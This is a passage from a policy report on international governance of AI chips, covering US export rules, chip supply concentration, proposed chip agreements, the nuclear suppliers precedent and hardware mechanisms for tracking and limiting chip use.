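The US government has legal power over much of this production, even though most of it takes place in Asia. Export law ordinarily covers goods that leave a country's territory, but the US foreign direct product rule extends American law to goods that companies make abroad if those goods meet two conditions.

Under the American rule, a product's maker needs an American license if the product meets two conditions, even for a sale between two foreign companies that never passes through the United States. First, the company made the product directly with specified American technology or software, or in a plant where some major equipment is itself the product of such technology. Second, the seller knows that the product is bound for a country, company or use that the rule lists. Every advanced chip plant contains American machines, so nearly all advanced chips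 meet the first condition. In practice, Washington can decide which sales to control by changing the list of destinations.

The rule dates from 1959, but it became important to the chip industry in 2020, when the United States applied it to the Chinese company Huawei and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. The US government extended it to advanced computing chips bound for China in October 2022, and to HBM in December 2024. Epoch AI's account of the HBM market shows that the rule was effective. China had been a major buyer, but after the new controls American designers took nearly all of the supply. Advance notice weakened the controls, however. Suppliers had until the end of December 2024 to comply, and in that month alone Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers. At the prices used above, that sum would buy the memory for roughly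 a million H100s. Announcing an agreement's limits before they take effect would encourage a similar rush.

The rule has other limits that matter for an international agreement. The penalty for breaking it is severe for TSMC or Samsung, because they need American machines and customers, but a company that needs neither has little to lose. The rule also depends on what the seller knows. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese chip designer, but only after finding that a die it had made for this customer matched one in a Huawei AI processor. Finally, the rule applies to the movement of goods, so it cannot by itself limit what a lawful buyer does with them, although the US government can attach conditions to a license.

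The United States has also been reluctant to use the rule against allies that control a stage of production. When it tightened controls on chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had similar controls under their own laws. South Korea and Taiwan got no exemption. The United States therefore relies partly on negotiation to get the Dutch government's cooperation over ASML, even if it has a legal claim over the machines.

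The rule is an extra safeguard for refusing chips, because either Seoul or Washington can block a sale of Korean memory to a listed buyer. It does not help if the United States itself wants to leave the agreement. South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands would then have to block sales under their own laws, probably against American pressure. Washington also cannot use the rule to make a foreign company deliver. The rule makes any promise of supply less secure, because it gives the United States a veto at nearly every stage.

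### New plants outside Taiwan

Governments are paying to spread chip production more widely, mainly because they worry about depending on Taiwan. TSMC's first plant in Arizona makes 4-nanometer chips, and the company plans five more there as part of a $165 billion investment. CNAS reports that customers had booked the fourth plant's entire output before construction began. Intel started volume production of its most advanced process in Arizona in 2025. Samsung is building an advanced plant in Texas, and in 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract from Tesla to make AI chips there. In Japan, Rapidus, founded in 2022 with government money and IBM technology, aims to mass-produce 2-nanometer chips in 2027.

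TSMC's American plants put part of its production under the physical control of the US government. This makes the supply safer from a war and strengthens Washington's position against Taipei, but it doesn't add a new supplier. Intel, Samsung and Rapidus could each become an alternative for customers that TSMC turns away. If all three succeed, advanced fabrication will have four competing sellers instead of a single dominant one.

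This would weaken the argument less than it seems to, because all four companies buy EUV machines from ASML and other equipment from American and Japanese companies, and their governments are US allies or partners. One of the four is more likely to defy an agreed rule than TSMC alone would be, but ASML would still be the only supplier of EUV machines. New plants also take two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, according to CNAS, and that is for a company that already knows how to run one. Rapidus planned to take five years from its founding to mass production, with IBM's help. It will then still have to reach a good yield (the share of working chips per wafer) and win customers from TSMC.

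South Korea is the most significant case for enforcing an agreement when many countries build their own models. Samsung is the only company that makes advanced logic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packages, so it could in principle turn a Korean design into a finished accelerator without TSMC. South Korea would still need lithography machines from the Netherlands and equipment and software from the United States. But the machines it already has would keep working for some time if those countries cut it off, and a violation would need only a small share of Samsung's output. South Korea's new national program buys Nvidia chips because they are better and available sooner. If the country's allies limited those purchases against its will, the program would have a better alternative than any other national program outside the United States and China. Japan will be in a similar but weaker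 position if Rapidus succeeds, because Japan has no comparable HBM maker.

### A conflict over Taiwan

A war or blockade would remove most of the world's supply of new frontier chips, and designers could not quickly replace it. Companies other than TSMC make 10 percent of advanced wafers, nearly as many as the 12 percent that the four American designers used in 2025, and TSMC's Arizona plant adds more. But to move an accelerator to another foundry, designers have to redo the physical layout for that foundry's process, test the result and wait for production, which would probably take more than a year. The wafers also need packaging. When TSMC's Arizona plant produced its first wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, they still had to go to Taiwan for that step. Other industries that had lost their own supply would be competing for the same plants.

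Control over chips would also change. While production was down, the world would rely on chips it already had, which supplier states could not withhold. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Each existing chip would become far more valuable, so smugglers would earn more. China's own plants, although they lag behind, would make a larger share of new chips.

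Capturing TSMC's factories intact would not automatically give China a working chip industry. The plants need foreign parts, chemicals, software and maintenance, along with thousands of engineers willing to stay. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States could withhold most of these. Output would probably fall sharply, but by the earlier calculation, a few thousand good wafers would be enough for a single violation, and China would also control the packaging lines.

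After such a conflict, production would restart mainly in the United States and South Korea. Fewer countries would fabricate and package chips, and the US government would have direct power over more of their output. Refusing chips to outsiders might then be easier to organize, but other countries would have just seen how dangerous it is to rely on a distant supplier. Those able to build their own plants would have a strong reason to do so, whatever an AI agreement offered them.

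## Making access to chips conditional: proposals and the nuclear precedent

Supplier states could sell chips only to buyers that accept a set of rules, and this would require no new technology. Governments have controlled nuclear exports in a similar way since the 1970s, and the main proposals for chips borrow from that system.

### Tracking chips and cutting off buyers

A supplier that attaches conditions to a sale needs a way to detect violations. Belfield's proposal for an international supply rule, the Secure Chips Agreement, would start by giving every advanced chip a unique identifier. Makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a registry, which would track the chip from the factory to the data center to its destruction. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough for a first version. But with only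 those six reporting, the registry would not show where a chip went after Nvidia sold it to a server maker, even if a reseller later shipped the server abroad.

The next step is a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at any given time. If a chip turns up where it shouldn't be, the last recorded holder is held accountable. Every company therefore has a reason to check its customers and make sure the next holder signs for each chip.

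Auditors would then visit a random sample of sites. Belfield expects this to catch a large diversion without anyone checking every chip, and a simple calculation supports this. The registry might list 20 million chips, roughly the number of H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If 290,000 of them were missing, enough for the training run at ten times the cap in the earlier example, auditors who asked to see 200 chips picked at random would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only 29,000 were missing, they would have to ask for about 2,100 for the same chance. Auditors would need the identifiers because an owner could otherwise show them the same chip twice.

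A missing chip doesn't prove a violation, because it may have failed and been scrapped. But an owner can also claim to have scrapped a chip that it sold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting every broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. One is an itemized list of all the nuclear material at a site, which the agency compares with earlier reports and its inspectors' own measurements. A data center could confidentially file a similar list of its chips, memory and networking equipment. The opening stock, plus deliveries,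 minus transfers and certified destruction, should equal what inspectors find on site. Krawec considers this hard to carry out for now because no central body has the power to demand such lists. That seems too pessimistic where access to chips is conditional, since a supplier state could make the list a term of sale without waiting for a new agency.

The last step is to refuse further supply. Belfield argues that this is a serious penalty because new generations of advanced chips overtake old ones within a few years, or even months, so developers can't rely on a stockpile and have to keep buying to stay competitive. If training compute kept doubling every six months, as it did up to early 2023, a stock of chips that could complete a frontier training run in 100 days would need 400 days to complete one a year later.

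A country that only wants to exceed a fixed cap is under less pressure, because the cap doesn't rise as chips improve. An agreement that stopped the frontier from advancing would also stop old chips from falling behind it, which would remove much of the pressure that Belfield relies on. The supplier would still have some leverage over the buyer because chips wear out, but that would take years to have an effect.

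### Three designs

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies take the main role in running such a system. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undermining either commitment. At first the arrangement could look much like CoCom, the Cold War export control committee, with added procedures to restrain its most powerful members. An international organization would set the standards, and each member would put them into its own law.

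Belfield's agreement needs only the chip-producing states to take an active part. They would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that regulate frontier AI properly, as judged by a new International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA. Belfield expects producers to join because they will regulate their own companies anyway and would not want to supply a "compute haven" whose lax rules attract developers.

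Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to stop all development toward superintelligence. It would start with the United States and China, which would at first be the only members of its governing Executive Council.

| | Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | US–China treaty (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Members negotiate standards; the United States and its allies control supply | Producer states, relying on the agency's findings | The Executive Council, advised by a technical body |
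| Who is bound | Members, through their own laws | Producers, and any country that wants many advanced chips | All parties, including the United States and China |
| What a refusing state loses | Frontier chips and AI software, and a share of the benefits | Large purchases of the most advanced chips | AI chips and the machines to make them; it may also face sanctions |

Scher and colleagues' articles on chips are the most detailed of the three. Within 120 days, each party would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site that inspectors can visit. It would also file a register of the chips with the treaty's technical body within that time and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips, even within one country, would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

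New chips would be monitored from fabrication onward. Monitors would cover memory, logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly, and production would stop at any plant they could not track, much as in Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of certain missile plants for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes x-raying the vehicles that left. Chips are harder to monitor because nobody can tell what a chip does from the outside.

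The technical body would normally approve chip sales between parties and refuse sales to outsiders. The treaty is stricter about chipmaking machines, which even a party would need the Executive Council's unanimous consent to buy, because a factory can go on producing chips for many years after the first ones are out of date. Without this rule, a country could join, build up its own chip industry with equipment bought from other members, and then leave. The Council could also limit the world's annual output of AI chips so that no party could accumulate enough to get far ahead soon after withdrawing.

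These designs offer very different things to countries that want their own models. O'Keefe and Belfield would let a compliant country train frontier models under supervision, so access to chips is a real reward for such a country. Scher and colleagues' treaty would let a member run existing models and train small ones, but the member would have to give up the frontier model it wanted the chips for. The tighter the shared limit on training, the weaker chips are as an incentive to join, and the more the agreement has to rely on withholding them.

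O'Keefe concedes that Chips for Peace probably works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. National programs also create a problem for the proposal because a government is likely to be more lenient with a project it funds itself. Concentrated chip supply does not solve this problem. If a government fails to apply the rules, other members can threaten to expel it and cut off its chips, but they would have to threaten more and more of their own allies as national programs spread.

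The proposals also differ on China's role. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join. Belfield accepts that China might see his agreement as hostile, but argues that it would at least offer China a way to regain access to advanced chips, which the existing American controls do not. Scher and colleagues would monitor China's chip plants in the same way as everyone else's, so China would be agreeing not to become an alternative supplier. In return, China would get a veto over the treaty's main decisions.

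Another difficulty with using chips as a reward, O'Keefe warns, is that a country might accept chips and model weights as its share of the benefits, then leave the agreement and keep them. Renting out computing power avoids this problem, because the owner can cut off access. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would by default let even non-members rent chips in monitored data centers, although members could withdraw that permission. O'Keefe and Belfield would also like chips to have built-in functions that limit their use after they are sold.

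### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came closest to trying limits of this kind in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains. Eighteen allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could buy chips without limit. China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained almost completely cut off. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Saudi Arabia, were in the middle tier and faced quotas.

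The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the quantities, in advanced GPUs of the time:

| Buyer in the middle tier | Limit |
|---|---|
| Anyone placing small orders | About 1,700 without a license, outside the country's quota |
| All ordinary buyers in one country together | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government signed an arrangement with Washington | 100,000 |
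| A "national verified end user", a company that met security standards | 320,000 over two years |
| A "universal verified end user", a company from a close ally that met the same standards | 7 percent of its worldwide AI computing capacity in any one country |

The arrangement that doubled a country's chip quota is a small-scale example of conditional access. In return for more chips, a government would have aligned its export controls, technology security and clean-energy policy with Washington's. The decision on an ordinary license application depended on whether the country had used up its quota, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

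Under the assumptions used earlier, the basic quota of 50,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days and a run of 10^27 in about 580. The quota would therefore have slowed a violation of a 10^26 cap but not prevented it. A single national verified company with 320,000 chips could have completed the 10^27 run in about three months. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that licenses exports, says that chips sold to verified companies did not count toward the host country's quota and that the count began only on January 1, 2025, so the quota limited only new sales to companies that BIS had not vetted.

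The exemption for small orders was another gap. The rule's text, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), applies it per buyer per calendar year, so about 170 buyers, each buying up to the limit, could have collected 290,000 chips in one year. Somebody would probably have noticed 170 front companies, but only by looking for links between individually lawful orders.

The rule did little to check how buyers used their chips. A company in one of the eighteen allied countries signed a certificate once, promising among other things not to rent the chips to outsiders for training the largest closed models. The seller had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer was receiving the equivalent of about 16,000 H100s.

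Rhodium Group infers three aims behind the rule: to keep frontier training in the United States and trusted countries, to tie other countries to American technology before China could offer an alternative, and to deny China advanced chips. None of these aims was a common limit on frontier AI. American developers and the South Korean and Japanese programs described earlier could train models as large as they liked. The rule therefore tested the paperwork and what other governments would tolerate, more than it tested an agreement in which the suppliers also limit themselves.

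Governments and companies objected at once. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the eighteen allies, so the rule divided the EU's single market. Rhodium Group thought some of the caps made little commercial sense and could soon be out of date. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration withdrew the rule. BIS's reasons, given in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), were that the rule would have held back American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS never enforced the quotas, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

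BIS formally removed most of the rule on November 19, 2026, a year and a half after announcing its withdrawal, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The removal was part of new controls aimed mainly at rented computing. BIS kept the provision that extends the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to every destination, so the US government still has the legal reach to bring country quotas back.

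Other governments have reason to be wary of such an offer. A country that had changed its export laws in January 2025 to earn the higher quota would have lost it within four months. This would have done it little harm, because the limits disappeared too. But the episode shows how quickly a single supplier state can change terms that other countries have planned around, and it supports O'Keefe's case for procedures that restrain the most powerful members.

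### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Nuclear exporters have half a century of experience with conditional supply. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its government called the explosion peaceful. The next year, seven supplier governments (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) began meeting in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

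The group published its first guidelines in 1978. They contain a "trigger list" of reactors, nuclear materials, and equipment for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. A member may sell an item on the list only if the buyer agrees to accept IAEA inspections of it, guard it properly, and not use it for any nuclear explosive. Members also agreed to be especially cautious about exports for enrichment and plutonium separation. Each government applies the guidelines, which aren't a treaty, through its own export law. The group makes decisions by consensus.

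For its first 14 years, the Nuclear Suppliers Group required inspections only of what its members sold, so a buyer could run a secret program beside the inspected one. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq's weapons program had bought much of its equipment, often ordinary industrial machinery, from companies in member countries. In 1992 the group added a second list to cover such dual-use goods. Its members also agreed to supply the nuclear items on the original list only to countries that put all their nuclear activities under inspection, with an exception for the five recognized nuclear powers. Members of a chip agreement would also have to choose between inspecting only the chips they supply and inspecting everything the buyer has.

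In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco, and he took Urenco's centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. Pakistan then exploited a gap in export controls by buying the parts separately, largely in Europe, where companies could often sell a component legally even though a complete centrifuge would have needed a license. Khan's network later sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. One of its suppliers was a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts from that factory to Libya.

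Belfield's contrast between the many makers of nuclear goods and the few companies at some stages of chip production is most persuasive when applied to Khan. He could bypass the main suppliers because a good machine shop could make many centrifuge parts. No machine shop can make an EUV machine, and a stolen chip design is of little use without an advanced foundry. Someone imitating Khan today would probably have more success reselling finished chips than setting up a secret chip factory.

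The group's other well-known failure was political. In September 2008, under heavy pressure from the United States, it exempted India from the requirement to put all nuclear activities under inspection. India got access to foreign reactors and fuel, although it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept both its weapons and its uninspected military plants. Several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, had objected, but the need for consensus gave them little protection once the United States, the largest supplier, had decided that India mattered more than the inspection requirement. China later agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, saying that an older commitment covered them.

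India's experience also shows how refusing further supply can fail. The United States had promised to fuel the Tarapur nuclear power plant near Mumbai, but a 1978 American law barred exports to countries that did not accept inspections of all their nuclear activities. After years of argument, France took over the deliveries in the early 1980s, with American agreement. With a second seller available, the refusal did little to change India's policy. India regarded it as a broken contract and put more effort into developing its own fuel and reactors.

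### Supply or demand?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine do today. Since the suppliers first met, only Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons and kept them, while South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Scholars disagree about how much of this restraint comes from export controls.

In *Importing the Bomb*, Matthew Kroenig (2009) found statistically that countries that received sensitive nuclear help, such as a plant for making bomb material, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. If the help was a cause, withholding it should make a bomb less likely. But governments that badly want a bomb are also the ones that seek help, which could explain the correlation. Controlling for a country's enemies and wealth reduces this problem, but nobody can measure a government's determination directly.

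In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, R. Scott Kemp (2014) disputes the technical basis for controls on nuclear technology. He concludes from the history of centrifuge programs that small teams with modest equipment and little foreign help could build simple centrifuges good enough for a weapons program. If many countries could have made a bomb this way and did not, the lists of controlled goods cannot be the main thing that stopped them. Kemp therefore argues that governments should pay more attention to why countries want nuclear weapons.

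In the 1970s, France agreed to sell plutonium separation plants to South Korea and Pakistan, but both deals collapsed after American pressure. South Korea, which relied on American troops for its defense and on American loans and technology for its power reactors, did not find another route to the bomb. Pakistan, which had lost a war to India in 1971 and had no comparable protector, turned to Khan's centrifuges and tested weapons in 1998. Canceling the sales delayed Pakistan's program but ended a program only in South Korea, where the government had other reasons to stop. These cases suggest that supply controls mainly delay a determined country, and that the value of the delay depends on what else is weakening its resolve.

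The two sides of this dispute have different implications for chips. Kemp's argument depends on an old, simple centrifuge being good enough. There is no equally simple way to make hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so controls on chip supply should be harder to evade than controls on centrifuge parts. But if weak demand was a major reason so few countries built nuclear weapons, chip suppliers will have a harder job than nuclear suppliers did, because most governments have never seriously wanted a bomb and many now want powerful AI.

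### Where chips differ from nuclear material

Uranium and plutonium last so long that a country that has made enough for a bomb doesn't need its supplier again. Plutonium-239, the kind used in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. But chips lose their value within years, which gives their supplier continuing influence. A better nuclear comparison is reactor fuel, which a power plant needs regularly. Even a regular need gives a supplier little influence if someone else is willing to sell, though, as Tarapur showed.

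A violation would also involve far more material with chips than with plutonium. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. An eight-chip H100 server weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so the 290,000 chips in the earlier example would fill servers weighing about 4,700 tonnes. Nuclear inspectors must account for tiny losses in plants that handle powders and liquids, where measurements are never exact. Chips can be counted individually, and inspectors could lose track of a few hundred without missing a violation of this size.

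Chips are much harder to restrict politically than nuclear material, because so many people use them for ordinary purposes. About thirty countries run nuclear power plants, but companies and public services almost everywhere use data centers. O'Keefe calls chips' far wider range of harmless uses the most glaring flaw in comparing them with highly enriched uranium. Refusing a country advanced chips would hold back its hospitals and banks along with its frontier AI program. This makes the threat more powerful, but also gives people in supplier states more reason to oppose carrying it out.

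Exemptions can reduce the harm. Belfield cites an estimate that advanced AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The White House expected the great majority of orders to fall below the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 1,700 GPUs. A supply rule could therefore exempt most buyers and focus on the few that can train frontier models. These would include cloud companies, whose chips serve thousands of customers.

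For these large buyers, the most important difference between chips and nuclear material is that chips do not come in civilian and military grades. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. An inspector can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample, but cannot tell from examining an H100 whether it has been used to answer customers' questions or for a forbidden training run.

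## Verifying and limiting use through hardware

Conditions of sale are not enough on their own, because a buyer can change how it uses the chips after delivery. A hardware-enabled mechanism would keep reporting on a chip, or limiting it, for as long as the chip is in use.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware and rates how ready each one is for use. Some, such as checking cloud companies' billing records, need no new technology. Those that an international agreement would need most are generally the least ready.

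### Locating a chip by signal delay

To check a chip's location, a server at a known site sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The signature identifies the chip, and the response time limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 2 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 600 km there and back, so the chip is within 300 km of the server.

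The chip is usually well inside this radius, because light in optical fiber covers only about 200 km per millisecond, cables seldom run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. Every tenth of a millisecond spent on signing adds 15 km to the radius. These errors all make the chip look farther away than it is. An owner can increase the error by delaying the answer, but cannot make the signal arrive early.

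With several servers, the operator can draw a circle around each and place the chip where the circles overlap. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The accuracy is about 20 miles at best, according to a Georgetown University estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is accurate enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia has not gone to Beijing, but too coarse to distinguish a data center in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

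Location checks would help a supplier state enforce a limit on how many chips each country holds. They don't reveal who is using a chip or what for. They also fail if someone copies a chip's secret key, because another device in the approved country could then answer in the chip's place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as the main security problem with the method.

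### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The United States is close to requiring location checks, or something like them, by law. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that BIS has too few resources to follow smuggled chips through many countries and companies. Lawmakers therefore want technology in the chips to help track them. The Chip Security Act of May 2025 would have required chipmakers to add location technology to chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

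The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 is looser. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose periodic audits instead of location signals. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, and that an owner who knows when an audit is coming can prepare for it.

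As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip bills for the first time two days earlier, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to attach the act and two related bills to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law in some form.

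In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Other evidence supports Foster. Nvidia has called location checks by software "technically feasible to develop", according to the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill. Dorsey (2026) also mentions a demonstration on H100s in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

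Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software also estimates a chip's location, using server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. Even if each counted as four H100s, they would make up only about 2 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

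Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a customer that refuses. According to Voltgrid News, only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support the signed reports the tool relies on. Still, some companies will accept tracking in return for chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a server company with customers in Malaysia saying it would readily install the software if this got its orders approved.

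The bill and the software both serve American export controls. Nvidia's customers use the software to prepare for BIS audits, and the bill covers only chips sent abroad. An agreement that also limited the United States would have to extend the checks to American data centers and send the results to a body that other members trust.

### Counting operations and licensing them

A usage meter counts the operations that a chip performs. The H100 already has counters that help engineers find faults in software, but Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a dishonest owner because Nvidia did not design them to resist tampering. Another proposal is to spread thousands of small security circuits across each chip. If each circuit had 40,000 transistors, 10,000 circuits would use 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

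Each chip would send its readings to a regulator or treaty body, which would add them up. In the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run, each of 29,000 H100s performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. If all of a country's chips together have performed fewer than 10^26 operations, the country cannot have broken a cap of that size. But 29,000 chips that spent the 100 days serving customers could show the same total as the forbidden run, so a meter alone provides very little evidence of whether a country with many busy chips has kept to the cap.

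A meter can also limit use if it is combined with an expiring license. The chip would start with an allowance of operations. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop or slow to about 1 percent of its normal speed. To renew the license, the chip would produce a new random number, and the licensing authority would sign it with a secret key. The chip would check the signature and restore the allowance. Because the number is different each time, the owner could not reuse an old license. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so part of this technology is familiar. But Sastry and colleagues called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative".

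Expiring licenses would give a chip supplier continuing influence, like that of a reactor's fuel supplier. In the earlier example, 29,000 H100s reach ten times the cap by running for 1,000 days. An authority that licensed 100 days of work at a time would have nine chances to refuse a renewal, but it would need another source of information to know that it should refuse.

### Limiting connections between chips

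Training a frontier model takes far more connected chips than running one, and Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent large training runs. In their example, a group of 128 chips has fast links within the group but only a very slow link to anything else. Inspectors would check the cables and the data rate, and could then conclude, without seeing the owner's code, that the group could not take part efficiently in a larger training run.

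The right limit depends on how much data training has to send. Suppose several such groups train a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and each group sends one 16-bit number per parameter, or 2 terabytes in total, in every exchange. An exchange takes 33 minutes if the whole group can send 1 gigabyte per second, and 23 days if it can send only 1 megabyte per second. The slower link could still serve users, because 100,000 tokens per second (a token is a piece of text about four characters long) take only 0.4 megabytes per second.

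A proposal that grew out of a BIS consultation would set the limit at 1 gigabyte per second, which may be too high because some newer training methods exchange results much less often. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that a startup trained across several continents, synchronized only every 38 minutes, so even a 33-minute exchange would fit between synchronizations. Developers can also compress the data they send. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would block frontier training but allow legitimate scientific computing.

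### Checking records of training runs

A treaty body could also ask owners to show what their chips did. During training, the chips' built-in software would save copies of the model's parameters at intervals and compute a hash of each, a short code that changes if the copy changes. Inspectors would receive the hashes, which don't reveal the model but would let them detect if the developer altered the copies later. They would then choose parts of the run at random and repeat them in a data center that both sides trust. If the results match, the developer probably carried out the run as declared.

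This does not rule out a second, undeclared run. To do that, the owner has to show that its chips had no time for one. On the earlier assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.9 million chip-days (days of work by one H100). An owner of 100,000 H100s has 10 million chip-days in 100 days, so it has to account for more than 71 percent of them. An owner of a million H100s has to account for more than 97 percent. A small national program could therefore clear itself more easily than the United States or China could. Scher and Thiergart warn that this argument is hard to make with most methods of classifying what chips did, and that a data center both sides trust is "a tall order".

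A chip can also sign a statement about the program it is running. The signature would come from a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the chip's owner cannot look into. The H100 has one, but Ansari reports that in that generation it did not cover work spread over many GPUs. That version is therefore better suited to showing that a developer ran a particular safety test on a model than to recording a whole frontier training run.

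### Monitors outside the chip

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a secure processor placed beside an AI chip in a sealed enclosure. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through it. It can count operations, compare the chip's memory with the work the owner declared, or block links to unapproved chips. The parties can change its rules without redesigning the AI chip. If someone opens the enclosure, the processor erases its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip.

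Because the processor is separate, technicians could add it to chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. Petrie and colleagues, who proposed the design, are confident that some variant is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Nobody has published how much an AI chip would slow down if all its data went through a second processor.

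Simpler monitors measure a data center's electricity use or network traffic. In one set of tests, software that combined such signals with data on processor use recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those tests used cooperative data centers, though, and Ansari found no systematic test against owners trying to disguise their work. Inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from a large climate simulation by electricity use alone. They could use these monitors to decide which sites to visit, but not to establish whether a violation had taken place.

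### Whether the mechanisms would arrive in time

Ansari relies on an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop mechanisms built into the chip, and that it would take about 4 more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If development began at the end of 2026, the process would end between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

By then, chip suppliers may have lost their power to impose the mechanisms. Ansari expects that power to weaken as more countries learn to make advanced chips and developers learn to spread training over many sites, lasting until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and about 2036 on optimistic ones. Even the fastest schedule would slightly miss the 2032 date, while the slowest would meet the 2036 date with a year or two to spare. These dates are rough scenarios, not forecasts, but they give little reason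 to think governments can wait. Even widespread deployment could leave millions of older chips without the mechanisms, and a violator needs only a few hundred thousand.

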